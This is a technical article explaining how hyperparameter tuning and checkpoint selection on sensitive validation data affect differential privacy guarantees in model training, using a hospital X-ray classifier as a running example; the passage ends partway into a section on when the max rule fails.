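# The privacy cost of tuning and checkpoint selection in differentially private training, and selection by report noisy max

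## Differential privacy, training runs and validation data

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one person in its input data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistical queries on databases of personal records, and it has since become the usual way to give formal privacy guarantees for machine learning models. Each guarantee covers a particular procedure, such as one training run. But people who build models usually try several settings, save several versions, score them on real data and keep the best, and these steps also use sensitive data.

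Suppose a hospital wants to share an image classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. It has 60,000 labelled X-rays, each from a different patient. It trains the classifier on 50,000 of them under DP, saves a copy after each of 20 passes over the data, and wants to release the best copy. To find the best one, it has to test them on X-rays of real patients.

### The guarantee

A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

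$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. For example, $D$ could be the hospital's training set and $D'$ the same set without one patient's X-ray. $M$ is the whole training procedure, which is random because it adds noise, and $S$ is any set of models an outsider might care about, such as "all models that are 99% confident this patient has pneumonia". If $\delta = 0$, including the patient's X-ray can make that outcome at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as it would be without it. It can also lower the probability by at most the same factor, since $D$ and $D'$ can be swapped in the formula.

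The factor is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 22,026 at $\varepsilon = 10$. Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that an observer's odds between two neighbouring datasets can change by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose someone knows every record in the training set except whether one particular patient is in it, and starts at fifty-fifty. After studying the model, that person can be at most 73% sure at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the limit is 99.995%, so the guarantee barely restricts how certain they can become.

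Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) class $\varepsilon \le 1$ as a strong guarantee and anything up to 10 as a reasonable one in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google. They concede that values near 10 look dubious on the bare definition, but argue that real attackers know much less than the definition supposes, and that the usual calculation assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate step of training, when most developers release only the final model. This is fairly convincing if the worry is that someone will rebuild a whole X-ray from the model. It is less convincing if the worry is that someone will learn whether a given patient was in the data at all, because the definition is about exactly that, and learning that someone was in a dataset of cancer patients would reveal their diagnosis.

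The $\delta$ term allows some slack in the bound at $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the procedure exposes each record with probability $\delta$, so the expected number of exposures among $n$ records is $\delta n$. The standard advice is therefore to keep $\delta$ far below $1/n$. For the hospital's 50,000 training records, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ gives at most 0.05 expected exposures. With the noise that private training uses, failures are less severe than this worst case, because a looser bound still holds when the bound at $\varepsilon$ fails.

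### Neighbours and sensitivity

Two datasets can "differ in one record" in two common ways. Under add-or-remove-one, one dataset has an extra record. Under replace-one, both have the same size and one record has a different value. The choice changes what $\varepsilon$ means. Suppose each record is a number between −1 and 1 and the hospital publishes the sum. Adding or removing a record moves the sum by at most 1, while swapping a −1 for a +1 moves it by 2. A replace-one guarantee is therefore roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove-one guarantee with the same $\varepsilon$. Both definitions are in use. *DPImageBench* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods for generating private synthetic images. Eight came with the add-or-remove-one definition, three with replace-one and one with both.

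The most that one record can change a computed number is that computation's sensitivity:

$$\Delta f = \max_{D, D'} |f(D) - f(D')|,$$

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring pairs. When the output is a vector, the length of the difference takes the place of the absolute value. Sensitivity matters because it sets the amount of noise. To hide one person's effect on a number, the noise has to be large compared with the biggest effect that person could have had. The number of X-rays that a fixed model classifies correctly has sensitivity 1 under either definition, since one patient adds or removes at most one correct answer. Other quantities have no useful bound. One strange image could in principle have an enormous effect on the training of a neural network, and private training has to deal with that first.

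The privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. The hospital has one X-ray per patient, so protecting a record protects a patient. If each patient could contribute up to 20 X-rays, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2$ per image would imply only a weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon = 40$ per patient. Ponomareva and colleagues work through this calculation.

### DP-SGD

Neural networks ordinarily learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, meaning the direction of change in the model's parameters that would increase its error on that example fastest. It averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, adapted a private version, DP-SGD, to deep networks.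 Each of its steps has four parts:

1. Sample. Each of the $N$ training examples enters the batch independently with probability $q = L/N$, where $L$ is the intended batch size.
2. Clip. The program computes a gradient $g_i$ for each example in the batch and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit $C$: $\bar{g}_i = g_i / \max(1, \|g_i\|_2 / C)$.
3. Add noise. It sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divides by $L$ to get $\tilde{g}$.
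4. Update. It moves the parameters against the noisy gradient: $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \tilde{g}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

With $C = 4$, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 4 and one of length 3 stays as it is. No patient can then shift the sum by more than 4, so the sum has sensitivity $C$ under add-or-remove-one, and noise in proportion to $C$ masks any one patient's contribution. If sampling gives a patient only a 1% chance of being in a given batch, the privacy loss from that step falls by a factor of roughly a hundred, provided it was small to begin with. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), on verifiable private training, still describes DP-SGD with the same clipping, noise and update formulas.

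Every step reads the training data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. Under the basic rule, sequential composition, an $\varepsilon_1$-DP analysis and an $\varepsilon_2$-DP analysis of the same records are together $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)$-DP, and any $\delta$s add too. If the hospital publishes its patients' average age at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a model trained on the same patients at $\varepsilon = 2$, the total is $\varepsilon = 2.5$. The rule holds even if the hospital designs the second analysis after seeing the result of the first. Analyses of separate patients fall under a more lenient rule, parallel composition. Over thousands of training steps, though, simple addition gives totals too large to be useful.

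Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which Mironov proposed as a definition in its own right, is a better way of keeping the books. Instead of capping the worst-case ratio between the two output distributions $P$ and $Q$, it caps a kind of average of that ratio, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_{\alpha}(P \| Q) = \frac{\log \mathbb{E}[Z^{\alpha}]}{\alpha - 1}.$$

Here $Z = P(x)/Q(x)$ is the ratio at a random output $x$ drawn from $Q$. A procedure is $(\alpha, \rho)$-RDP if this divergence is at most $\rho$ for all neighbouring datasets. At any fixed $\alpha$, the $\rho$s of successive steps add. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ times the sensitivity gives $\rho = \alpha/(2\sigma^2)$ per step. The total is converted back at the end, using the fact that $(\alpha, \rho)$-RDP implies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-DP with $\varepsilon = \rho + \log(1/\delta)/(\alpha - 1)$.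 For example, with 100 steps, $\sigma = 40$, no sampling, and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the total is $\rho = 100\alpha/3200 = \alpha/32$, and at $\alpha = 20$ the conversion gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.23$. Converting each step separately gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.12 per step, or about 12 in total, and $\delta$ also grows to $10^{-3}$. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains formal proofs of the conversion rules, written for a proof assistant.

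The reduction in $\varepsilon$ also appears in actual training. Abadi and colleagues used a closely related method, the moments accountant, on a run with $q = 0.01$, $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. After 100 epochs, or passes over the data, it gave $\varepsilon = 1.26$, while the best general-purpose composition theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same training. After 400 epochs, the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. Under the moments accountant, four times as much training only about doubled $\varepsilon$.

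Post-processing is any further computation on a private output that does not go back to the sensitive data, and it leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. For example, the hospital can compress its finished model to fit on a phone with the same $\varepsilon$. DP-SGD itself relies on this property, because once a step has produced its noisy gradient, the update uses no more patient data. The guarantee therefore formally covers the entire sequence of noisy gradients and every version of the model that the run passes through. The hospital could publish all 20 saved copies with the same $\varepsilon$ as the last one alone.

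### Three sets of patients

The hospital uses its other 10,000 X-rays to judge models. It puts 5,000 in a validation set, which it uses to compare candidate models, and 5,000 in a test set, which it uses once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new patients. It keeps the sets separate because the model that wins a comparison has usually been a bit lucky on the validation data, so its score there tends to be too high. However, Gong and colleagues found that studies of private image synthesis commonly picked classifiers by their accuracy on the sensitive test set, which inflates the reported accuracy and also breaks DP.

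Differential privacy matters for the validation patients even though the model never learns from their data. The $\varepsilon$ from DP-SGD covers only the 50,000 training records. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, call held-out records "fresh" from a privacy perspective, which is right in the sense that nobody has yet used any privacy budget on them. But once the hospital scores its models on these records and announces a winner, the announcement depends on real patients' data.

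### Two kinds of choice

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The hospital has 20, one per epoch, and the last may not be the best. Choosing among them adds no privacy loss for the training patients, because the run's $\varepsilon$ already covers every checkpoint, but the choice can reveal information about the validation patients. To protect them too, the hospital can add noise to the 20 validation scores and disclose only which checkpoint has the highest noisy score, a method known as report noisy max.

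Choosing among separate training runs uses more of the privacy budget. Runs usually differ in their hyperparameters, the settings that the hospital fixes before training starts. In DP-SGD these include the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, the clipping limit $C$ and the noise level $\sigma$. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes DP-SGD's performance as highly sensitive to such settings. If $C$ is too small, clipping can leave the average gradient pointing the wrong way, while a large $C$ adds more noise. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, accuracy held steady for learning rates between 0.01 and 0.07 and dropped significantly when the rate was too high. The natural way to find the good range for a new dataset is to train several times.

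If the hospital trains five models with five learning rates, each at $\varepsilon = 2$, sequential composition puts the total for the training patients at 10, because all five runs read the same 50,000 records. Releasing only the winner does not automatically bring the total back to 2, since which model wins depends on all five results. Tighter bounds than simple addition exist, and Abadi and colleagues pointed to one in 2016, but someone has to apply them. Papernot and Steinke observed in 2021 that the privacy loss from a single DP-SGD run was well understood, while what tuning reveals was in practice "often ignored entirely". If the hospital compares the models on the validation set, the comparison also causes a privacy loss for the validation patients, in addition to the training patients' loss.

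Ponomareva and colleagues ask anyone who publishes a private model to state which uses of the data its $\varepsilon$ covers, and in particular whether it covers one training run or the tuning as well. When a model is published with only "$\varepsilon = 2$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$" and no such statement, it is safest to assume that these numbers cover only the training run that produced it, and not the choice of that run.

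## How picking the best model on sensitive data leaks information

Suppose the hospital has narrowed its 20 checkpoints down to two, A and B, and will release whichever classifies more validation X-rays correctly. If they tie, it releases B. Without the X-ray of one patient, Alice, the validation set has 4,999 X-rays, and A and B each classify 4,511 of them correctly, so the hospital releases B. Only A classifies Alice's X-ray correctly. With her X-ray in the set, A gets 4,512 right and B gets 4,511, so the hospital releases A.

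The two validation sets are neighbours, since they differ only in Alice's X-ray. For the outcome "the hospital releases A", the definition of differential privacy requires

$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0 + \delta.$$

No finite $\varepsilon$ satisfies the definition here unless $\delta = 1, and every procedure satisfies it at $\delta = 1$. Someone who has both checkpoints and the other 4,999 X-rays can count each checkpoint's correct answers, see that A and B tie without Alice, and conclude from the release of A that she is in the set. This observer is certain, whereas at $\varepsilon = 1$ an observer who started at fifty-fifty could be at most 73% sure.

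The selection leaks Alice's data however privately the hospital trained A and B, even at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients of the training patients, and Alice is not one of them. Both models are fixed by the time the hospital counts correct answers, and it adds no noise to the count. Tossing a coin to settle ties doesn't help either. The hospital would then release B half the time without Alice and never with her, so the selection is not $\varepsilon$-differentially private for any finite $\varepsilon$.

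### Eight outliers and a regularization weight

The same thing can happen with a hyperparameter and the training set. Papernot and Steinke built a small example around a support vector machine (SVM), a model that, in two dimensions, separates two classes of points with a straight line. For each training point $x$ with class $y = \pm 1$, their training procedure minimises

$$\|w\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\{0,\ 1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\},$$

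where $w$ and $b$ determine the line. The first term favours a wide margin on either side of the line. The second penalises points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. The regularization weight $\alpha$ sets how much that penalty counts, and it is the only hyperparameter.

They drew 40 training points from two round Gaussian clusters with standard deviation 1, the negative class centred at (7.86, −3.36) and the positive class at (6.42, −9.17). They trained the SVM with a range of weights $\alpha$ and recorded its training accuracy. Accuracy fell as $\alpha$ increased. They then added eight outliers to the negative class at (7.9, −8.0), which is 4.6 units from the negative centre and 1.9 from the positive centre. With the outliers included, accuracy peaked at an $\alpha$ of about 8.

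This is probably because misclassifying the outliers adds little to the loss when $\alpha$ is low. A higher weight moves the line towards the positive cluster until the outliers fall on the correct side. The outliers are eight of the 48 points, so classifying them correctly outweighs a few errors elsewhere.

Suppose the model's developer publishes the chosen weight. Even without seeing the SVM, an observer who knows roughly where the two clusters lie can run the same tuning with and without the outliers and compare the results with the published weight. A weight near 8 suggests that the outliers were in the data. This is a form of membership inference, an attack that tries to work out whether particular records were in a training set.

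The example is artificial, as Papernot and Steinke say. They chose the positions of the points to produce the effect, and they trained every SVM without differential privacy. The two datasets also differ in eight records, not one as neighbouring datasets do, and $\varepsilon$ grows with the size of a group, just as it does for one patient with several X-rays. *DUET* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a programming language for checking privacy proofs, gives the value for $k$ people as $k\varepsilon$. Under a tuning procedure with a respectable $\varepsilon = 1$, eight people together could therefore change the probability of selecting a setting by a factor of $e^8$, or about 2,981. So a shift caused by eight records doesn't by itself show that the guarantee fails for one.

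But we can add the outliers one at a time. If the random seed is fixed, so that tuning always gives the same answer on the same data, the winning weight must change at one or more of the eight additions. The datasets just before and after that addition are neighbours, and they give different weights with certainty. As in Alice's case, a single record changes the result, but here the record is in the training set instead of the validation set.

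### Retraining once with differential privacy

A common way to build a private model is to tune without privacy, keep the best setting, discard all the trial models, and train once more with DP-SGD. Papernot and Steinke point out that this still leaks information, even though the only model released comes from a private run.

Let $h(D)$ be the setting that tuning picks on dataset $D$, and let $M_h$ be DP-SGD with setting $h$. The guarantee for DP-SGD compares $M_h(D)$ with $M_h(D')$, where $D'$ is a neighbour of $D$ and $h$ is the same for both. The hospital's procedure, which includes tuning, gives $M_{h(D)}(D)$ on $D$ and $M_{h(D')}(D')$ on $D'$. If one patient changes the chosen setting, these are two different training procedures, and the $\varepsilon$ of DP-SGD doesn't limit how different their results can be. Post-processing doesn't fix this, because the non-private step comes first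 and the final run uses its result.

If the hospital publishes the setting with the model, as researchers usually do so that others can repeat their work, anyone can see whatever the setting reveals about the data. Keeping the setting secret offers limited protection, because an attacker may be able to infer it from the model's outputs. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack for someone who can query a model but doesn't know how its developer tuned it. The attacker trains many imitation models with different settings and picks the setting whose models produce confidence scores most like the target's. The learning rates found this way were close to the true ones. The attack then identified training records about as well as one that started with the real settings when the target was trained without DP, and slightly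 less well when it was trained with DP.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows how a non-private step before DP-SGD can weaken privacy, though the step it studies is deduplication, not tuning. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the experimenters picked one target image, added 256 near-copies of it to the data, and ran an off-the-shelf program to remove duplicates before training with DP-SGD. Whether the target was present determined what the program removed, so two datasets that began one image apart ended up 256 images apart. When the analysis of DP-SGD gave an $\varepsilon$ of 1, 1.5 or 3, a membership attack showed that the true $\varepsilon$ for the whole system was at least 7.5, 17 or 22, respectively. The analysis of DP-SGD was correct, but it covered only the deduplicated data, and the people who need protection are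 in the original data.

Tuning has the same fault as deduplication, but in a weaker form. A planted image can change 256 training examples through deduplication, but it can only change a learning rate or a batch size through tuning. The size of the effect is debatable, but the published $\varepsilon$ is wrong for the full procedure in both cases.

Researchers still tune this way, and some say so. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) chose each method's settings by validation accuracy on the group of examples the model handled worst. The paper says its privacy guarantees exclude this search, because the search would add the same privacy loss to every method and noise would make the comparison less accurate. This is mostly reasonable for ranking methods, although one method had an extra batch size to try on one dataset, so the privacy losses weren't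 quite equal. But it doesn't protect someone whose photograph is in the validation set. Judging by the worst group also makes it easier for one person to change the result. In a group of 100 images, a single image changes the accuracy by one percentage point.

### How much can one choice reveal?

The usual defence is that a choice carries very little information. A hyperparameter is typically a single number or one of a few categories, and Papernot and Steinke themselves call it a "narrow channel" for private information. In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) also consider it intuitive that hyperparameters leak much less than model parameters.

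If a developer saves 200 checkpoints and announces which one scored best, the announcement carries at most $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits of information. For the hospital's 20 checkpoints, the limit is 4.3 bits. An X-ray takes up hundreds of thousands of bits, so nobody could reconstruct one from the number of the winning checkpoint. The announcement also can't expose the whole validation set, since 7.6 bits can answer at most seven independent fifty-fifty questions.

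This is a sound argument against large-scale leakage, but it doesn't show that selection is differentially private. Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn about any one person, and a single bit can reveal whether Alice is in the validation set. As Ponomareva and colleagues point out, the adversary in the DP definition only has to decide between two datasets.

An output with fewer bits can have a larger $\varepsilon$. A neural network with 23.5 million parameters takes about 750 million bits to store at the usual precision, and DP-SGD can produce one with $\varepsilon = 1$. The choice between A and B is only one bit, but it has no finite $\varepsilon$. Privacy loss depends on how strongly one person's data can affect the output, and noise can weaken that effect however long the output is.

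A better defence is that ties like Alice's are rare, but how rare depends on the models. If A leads by 40 images, no single patient can change the winner. But suppose A and B are equally good and disagree on 200 of the other X-rays, with each disagreement equally likely to favour either one. The chance of an exact tie is then about 5.6%, so a patient like Alice would decide the result about one time in 18.

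Research on elections gives a similar result if each X-ray counts as a vote for the checkpoint that classifies it correctly. *How Private Are Commonly-Used Voting Rules?* (2018) uses a variant of DP in which the other votes are random, so the observer knows less than the standard definition assumes. Even so, with two candidates and $n$ random votes, each equally likely to go to either candidate, announcing only the winner gives $\varepsilon = 0$ with a $\delta$ of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 5,000 votes, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.014, while an acceptable $\delta$ would be far below $1/n$, or 0.0002.

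For most patients in most validation sets, the hospital's choice would reveal nothing. But the hospital can't promise this to Alice before it has seen the scores, and it can't safely check afterwards. Suppose it announces a winner only when the lead is at least two images. If model A leads by one without Alice and by two with her, the announcement reveals that she is in the data. Any exact rule of this kind has some point at which one more patient changes the outcome. Repeated choices add to the risk. A hospital that retrains every month and picks a new winner using the same validation patients gives each of them twelve chances a year to change the outcome.

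### What attacks have found

No attack published in 2025 or 2026 appears to identify anyone through a selected hyperparameter or checkpoint. The closest recent test is in the second half of the work by Pradhan and colleagues, who looked for extra leakage from tuning and found none.

They took image classifiers already trained on public photographs and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50 or 100 examples per class. They tuned the batch size, the learning rate and, for DP models, the clipping limit, either on the training data itself or on separate images from the same source. Choosing these settings on separate images reveals nothing about the training records. They then ran membership attacks on both sets of final models, at $\varepsilon = 1$, at $\varepsilon = 8$ and without DP, and compared how many training records the attacks caught at fixed false-alarm rates. Three comparisons,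 all for models without DP, were significant before a correction for the number of tests, but none were significant after it.

This is decent evidence that tuning adds little risk for an ordinary record in an ordinary dataset, but it doesn't cover Alice or the SVM outliers. The attacker saw only the final model and not the chosen settings, the results are averages over many images, and nobody selected images for how strongly they could affect the tuning. Both arms also drew their data from the same population, so tuning would often choose similar settings in each. Pradhan and colleagues note that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there isn't one, though they think the current theoretical bounds for private tuning are probably loose. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view of tuning by random repetition in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, where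 their most realistic attacker found hardly any extra leakage.

Researchers have studied validation records less. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) proposed a defence that uses the validation set during training, and tested whether attacks could tell validation records from test records. The attacks' advantage was below 1% on every dataset. But these were general-purpose attacks on a model's answers, and they didn't use the fact that one model had beaten another, which is what reveals information about Alice.

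Attacks on a different kind of selection have done much better. *CoLA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models whose developers first choose which records to train on, for example by keeping the most informative 40% of a large pool. The attacker tries to tell records that were in the pool, including those the developer rejected, from records that never were. Knowing the selection method, the attacker reruns it on many overlapping batches of candidate records and counts how often it picks each one. When the developer kept 40% of the pool, the attack ranked a random pool member above a random outsider 82% of the time, averaged over nine selection methods. A standard membership attack did so 55% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time. When the developer kept 20%, the figures were 61% for the new attack and 51% for the standard one.

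Being in the pool can itself be sensitive, as in Li and colleagues' examples of HIV screening and welfare applications. Their result shows that a choice made along the way can expose people whose data never enters the final model, including validation patients. It is weak evidence of how much a checkpoint number leaks, though, because selecting from thousands of records shapes everything the model learns, whereas the number of one checkpoint out of 20 is only 4.3 bits.

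Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that attacks through hyperparameters "exist in theory" and that training the final model with DP matters most. That priority seems right, because a model trained without DP can memorise whole records, however carefully it is chosen. But a failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, and a better one may be found. A developer who publishes an $\varepsilon$ promises a limit on every possible attack, and exact selection on sensitive data breaks that promise even if no one has exploited the leak yet.

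### Inflated accuracy is a separate problem

Choosing a checkpoint on the test set inflates its measured accuracy, which is a separate problem from privacy. Suppose all 20 checkpoints would be right on 90% of new patients. On a test set of 5,000 X-rays, each one's score would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 90.8% on average, and the hospital would report an improvement that doesn't exist. Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller.

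The bias and the leak need separate remedies. Keeping a separate test set removes the bias but doesn't protect Alice, who is in the validation set. Adding noise to the scores before picking a winner can limit what the choice reveals about her, but the winner's score on the same data will still tend to be too high. A lead of 4,512 to 4,511 is worthless as evidence that A is the better model, but a lead that narrow lets the choice of winner reveal information about Alice.

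When a hospital scores its models on patients who weren't in the training data, those patients lose privacy protection, while the training patients' guarantee is unaffected. Gong and colleagues attribute the risk to test and validation images sharing a distribution with the training data. That isn't quite right, because the patients used for scoring would lose just as much protection if their X-rays came from a different hospital with a different mix of patients.

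## Adding up the privacy cost of a training and selection pipeline

The hospital wants to publish one $\varepsilon$ that covers its training, validation and test patients. It can find this $\varepsilon$ by listing every step from the raw X-rays to the published model and noting whose records each step reads. The steps' $\varepsilon$ values add if they read the same records, but if they read separate records, the total is only the largest value. A step that uses only public data or the outputs of earlier private steps adds nothing to the total.

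Suppose that training costs $\varepsilon_t$ and that the noisy choice of a checkpoint costs $\varepsilon_v$. The list then looks like this:

| Step | Whose records it reads | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train with DP-SGD and save 20 checkpoints | Training patients | $\varepsilon_t$ |
| Score the checkpoints and choose one by report noisy max | Validation patients | $\varepsilon_v$ |
| Compress the chosen model to fit on a phone | Nobody's | 0 |
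| Publish its exact accuracy on the test set | Test patients | No finite $\varepsilon$ |

The last row is easy to miss. An exact score can expose a test patient, just as the exact choice between two checkpoints exposed Alice. A little noise is enough to fix this because the number of correct answers has sensitivity 1. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise typically shifts the count by about one answer, which moves the published accuracy by about 0.02 percentage points.

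People also leave preprocessing off the list. If the hospital rescales its images by the average brightness of the training X-rays, that average depends on every training patient. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, say that such statistics also need noise if the developer releases them or anything built on them. In their main benchmark, they rescaled each table's columns without noise for every method, and they tested fully private preprocessing separately on five datasets. The hospital can avoid the problem by rescaling with fixed constants from a public image collection.

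### Parallel composition

The rule for separate records is parallel composition, which Frank McSherry published in 2009. As Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West (2022) restate it in *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition*, if a database is split into disjoint parts by type of record and an $\varepsilon$-DP procedure runs on each part, publishing all the results is still $\varepsilon$-DP. If the procedures have different values $\varepsilon_i$, the total is the largest of them. For procedures that also have a $\delta_i$, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) give the total as $(\max_i \varepsilon_i, \max_i \delta_i)$ in *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning*.

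The rule can change the total by a factor of ten. Hoefler and colleagues' method computes two noisy statistics for each class of images and generates synthetic images from them. Both statistics are computed from the same images, so they share the class's budget of $\varepsilon = 10$, half each. Each image belongs to only one class, so the total for ten classes is still 10, rather than the 100 that simple addition would give.

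In these versions, each procedure uses only its own part of the data, but the hospital's selection step uses both the validation X-rays and the checkpoints, which come from the training X-rays. The rule still holds in this case, but it needs a separate proof.

Let $T$ be the training set and $V$ the validation set. Training produces a list of checkpoints, $c$, and is $(\varepsilon_t, \delta_t)$-DP. Selection takes $V$ and $c$ and returns the index $j$ of one checkpoint. For every fixed $c$, selection is $(\varepsilon_v, \delta_v)$-DP with respect to $V$. Assume an outsider sees both $c$ and $j$, which is at least as much as the hospital will release. Now add or remove one patient, who must be in either $T$ or $V$.

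If the patient is in $T$, then $V$ is the same in both cases. Selection does not use $T$ once the checkpoints exist, so for the training patients it is post-processing of $c$, and the bound is $(\varepsilon_t, \delta_t)$.

If the patient is in $V$, then $T$ is the same, and every list of checkpoints is exactly as likely as before. Let $S$ be any set of outcomes $(c, j)$, let $S_c$ be the choices $j$ that it contains for a given list $c$, and let $V'$ be the validation set after the change. Then

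$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr[(c,j) \in S \mid V] &= \sum_c \Pr[c]\,\Pr[j \in S_c \mid V, c] \\
&\le \sum_c \Pr[c]\left(e^{\varepsilon_v}\Pr[j \in S_c \mid V', c] + \delta_v\right) \\
&= e^{\varepsilon_v}\Pr[(c,j) \in S \mid V'] + \delta_v.
\end{aligned}$$

The bound is $(\varepsilon_v, \delta_v)$. Since the patient could be in either set, the guarantee for the whole pipeline is $(\max(\varepsilon_t, \varepsilon_v), \max(\delta_t, \delta_v))$.

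The proof requires selection to be private for every possible list of checkpoints. Report noisy max meets this condition when each checkpoint's score is its number of correct answers, because that number has sensitivity 1 for any model.

Reporting only the maximum can also hide a loss of privacy for one group of patients. With $\varepsilon_t = 1$ and $\varepsilon_v = 0.1$, the total is 1. If the hospital raises $\varepsilon_v$ to 1 to get a more accurate choice, the total is still 1, but the validation patients have lost most of their protection. Publishing both numbers and saying which patients each one covers is more informative.

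### Three pipelines

Here are the totals for three ways of building the classifier, with $\varepsilon_t = 1$ for each private training run and $\varepsilon_v = 1$ for one noisy selection:

| Pipeline | Training patients | Validation patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 checkpoints of one DP-SGD run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 classifiers trained on DP synthetic X-rays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten DP-SGD runs on the same patients | 10 | 1 | 10 |

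The usual step-by-step analysis of DP-SGD already covers every checkpoint of a single run, so comparing them adds no privacy loss for the training patients. This also holds for 2,000 checkpoints, or for an average of the last five. The only added privacy loss is $\varepsilon_v$ for the validation patients.

Some analyses, however, get a smaller $\varepsilon$ by assuming that outsiders see only the last model. In these analyses, the noise from later steps helps hide the effect of earlier ones, so a patient whose X-ray entered a batch thousands of steps ago gets extra protection. The smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't cover the checkpoint from epoch 12, which has had less noise added, or a choice that depends on all 20 checkpoints. A hospital can rely on it only if it releases the last model without comparing it with the others. Otherwise it must use the larger $\varepsilon$ from the step-by-step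 analysis.

Choosing among the checkpoints can increase $\varepsilon$ even when the checkpoints themselves don't. If the hospital picks the checkpoint with the lowest exact error on the training set, it reads all 50,000 training records again, this time without noise. The pipeline as a whole then has no finite $\varepsilon$.

**Classifiers trained on synthetic data.** In the second pipeline, the hospital uses DP-SGD to train an image generator, produces synthetic X-rays, and trains ordinary classifiers on those. Gong and colleagues evaluate private image generators this way, and one of their two options for choosing a classifier is a noisy comparison on separate sensitive images. The hospital uses the training patients' X-rays only to train the generator, so it can try 30 or 3,000 combinations of learning rate and network design for the classifiers without adding to those patients' privacy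 cost. The noisy comparison has a privacy cost of $\varepsilon_v$, so the total is again 1.

This covers tuning the classifiers but not the generator. If the hospital trains five generators at $\varepsilon = 1$ each and keeps the one with the best-looking images, simple addition gives a total privacy cost of $\varepsilon = 5$ for the training patients.

All ten runs in the third pipeline read the same training X-rays, so their privacy costs add up to 10. The noise in the selection step doesn't lower this total, because its size depends on how much one validation patient can change the scores, whereas a training patient can change the models themselves.

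The nine discarded models add to the privacy loss even though nobody outside the hospital sees them. Suppose each run produces a poor model with probability 0.5 if Alice is in the training set and about 0.18 if she isn't. The ratio is $e$, the largest that 1-DP allows. Suppose also that the selection always finds a good model if there is one. The hospital then releases a poor model only if all ten runs were poor, which happens about once in 1,000 times with Alice and once in 23 million times without her. These probabilities differ by a factor of $e^{10}$, even though only the winner is released.

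Real training runs are unlikely to be this bad, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, also conclude that if all we know about $K$ candidates is that each is $\varepsilon$-DP, releasing the best one is only $K\varepsilon$-DP. To keep the total $\varepsilon$ at 1, the hospital would have to train each of its ten models at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which usually makes all of them much less accurate. A smaller total can be proved for many runs, but this requires changing the procedure or knowing more about each run's privacy loss.

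Ten runs also have a lower total $\varepsilon$ if they use different patients' data. *Differentially Private Generalized Linear Models Revisited* (Arora, Bassily and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that splits the data into $m + 1$ chunks, trains one model on each of $m$ chunks at the full $\varepsilon$, and picks a model by report noisy max. The hospital could train ten models on 5,000 patients each and keep the total $\varepsilon$ at 1, but each model would train on only a tenth of the data.

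People sometimes overcount the privacy loss, as in another procedure from the same paper. It trains $K$ candidates on half the data at $\varepsilon/(2K)$ each, chooses among them on the other half at $\varepsilon/2$, and has a stated total of $\varepsilon$. Training uses $K \times \varepsilon/(2K) = \varepsilon/2$ on the first half, and selection uses $\varepsilon/2$ on the second, so the total is $\varepsilon/2$ by the max rule. The stated guarantee is valid, and would remain so if the procedure used twice the budget on each half.

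### When the max rule fails

The proof requires that each patient affect only one of the two sets and that each set go through only the listed steps. Both assumptions can easily fail.

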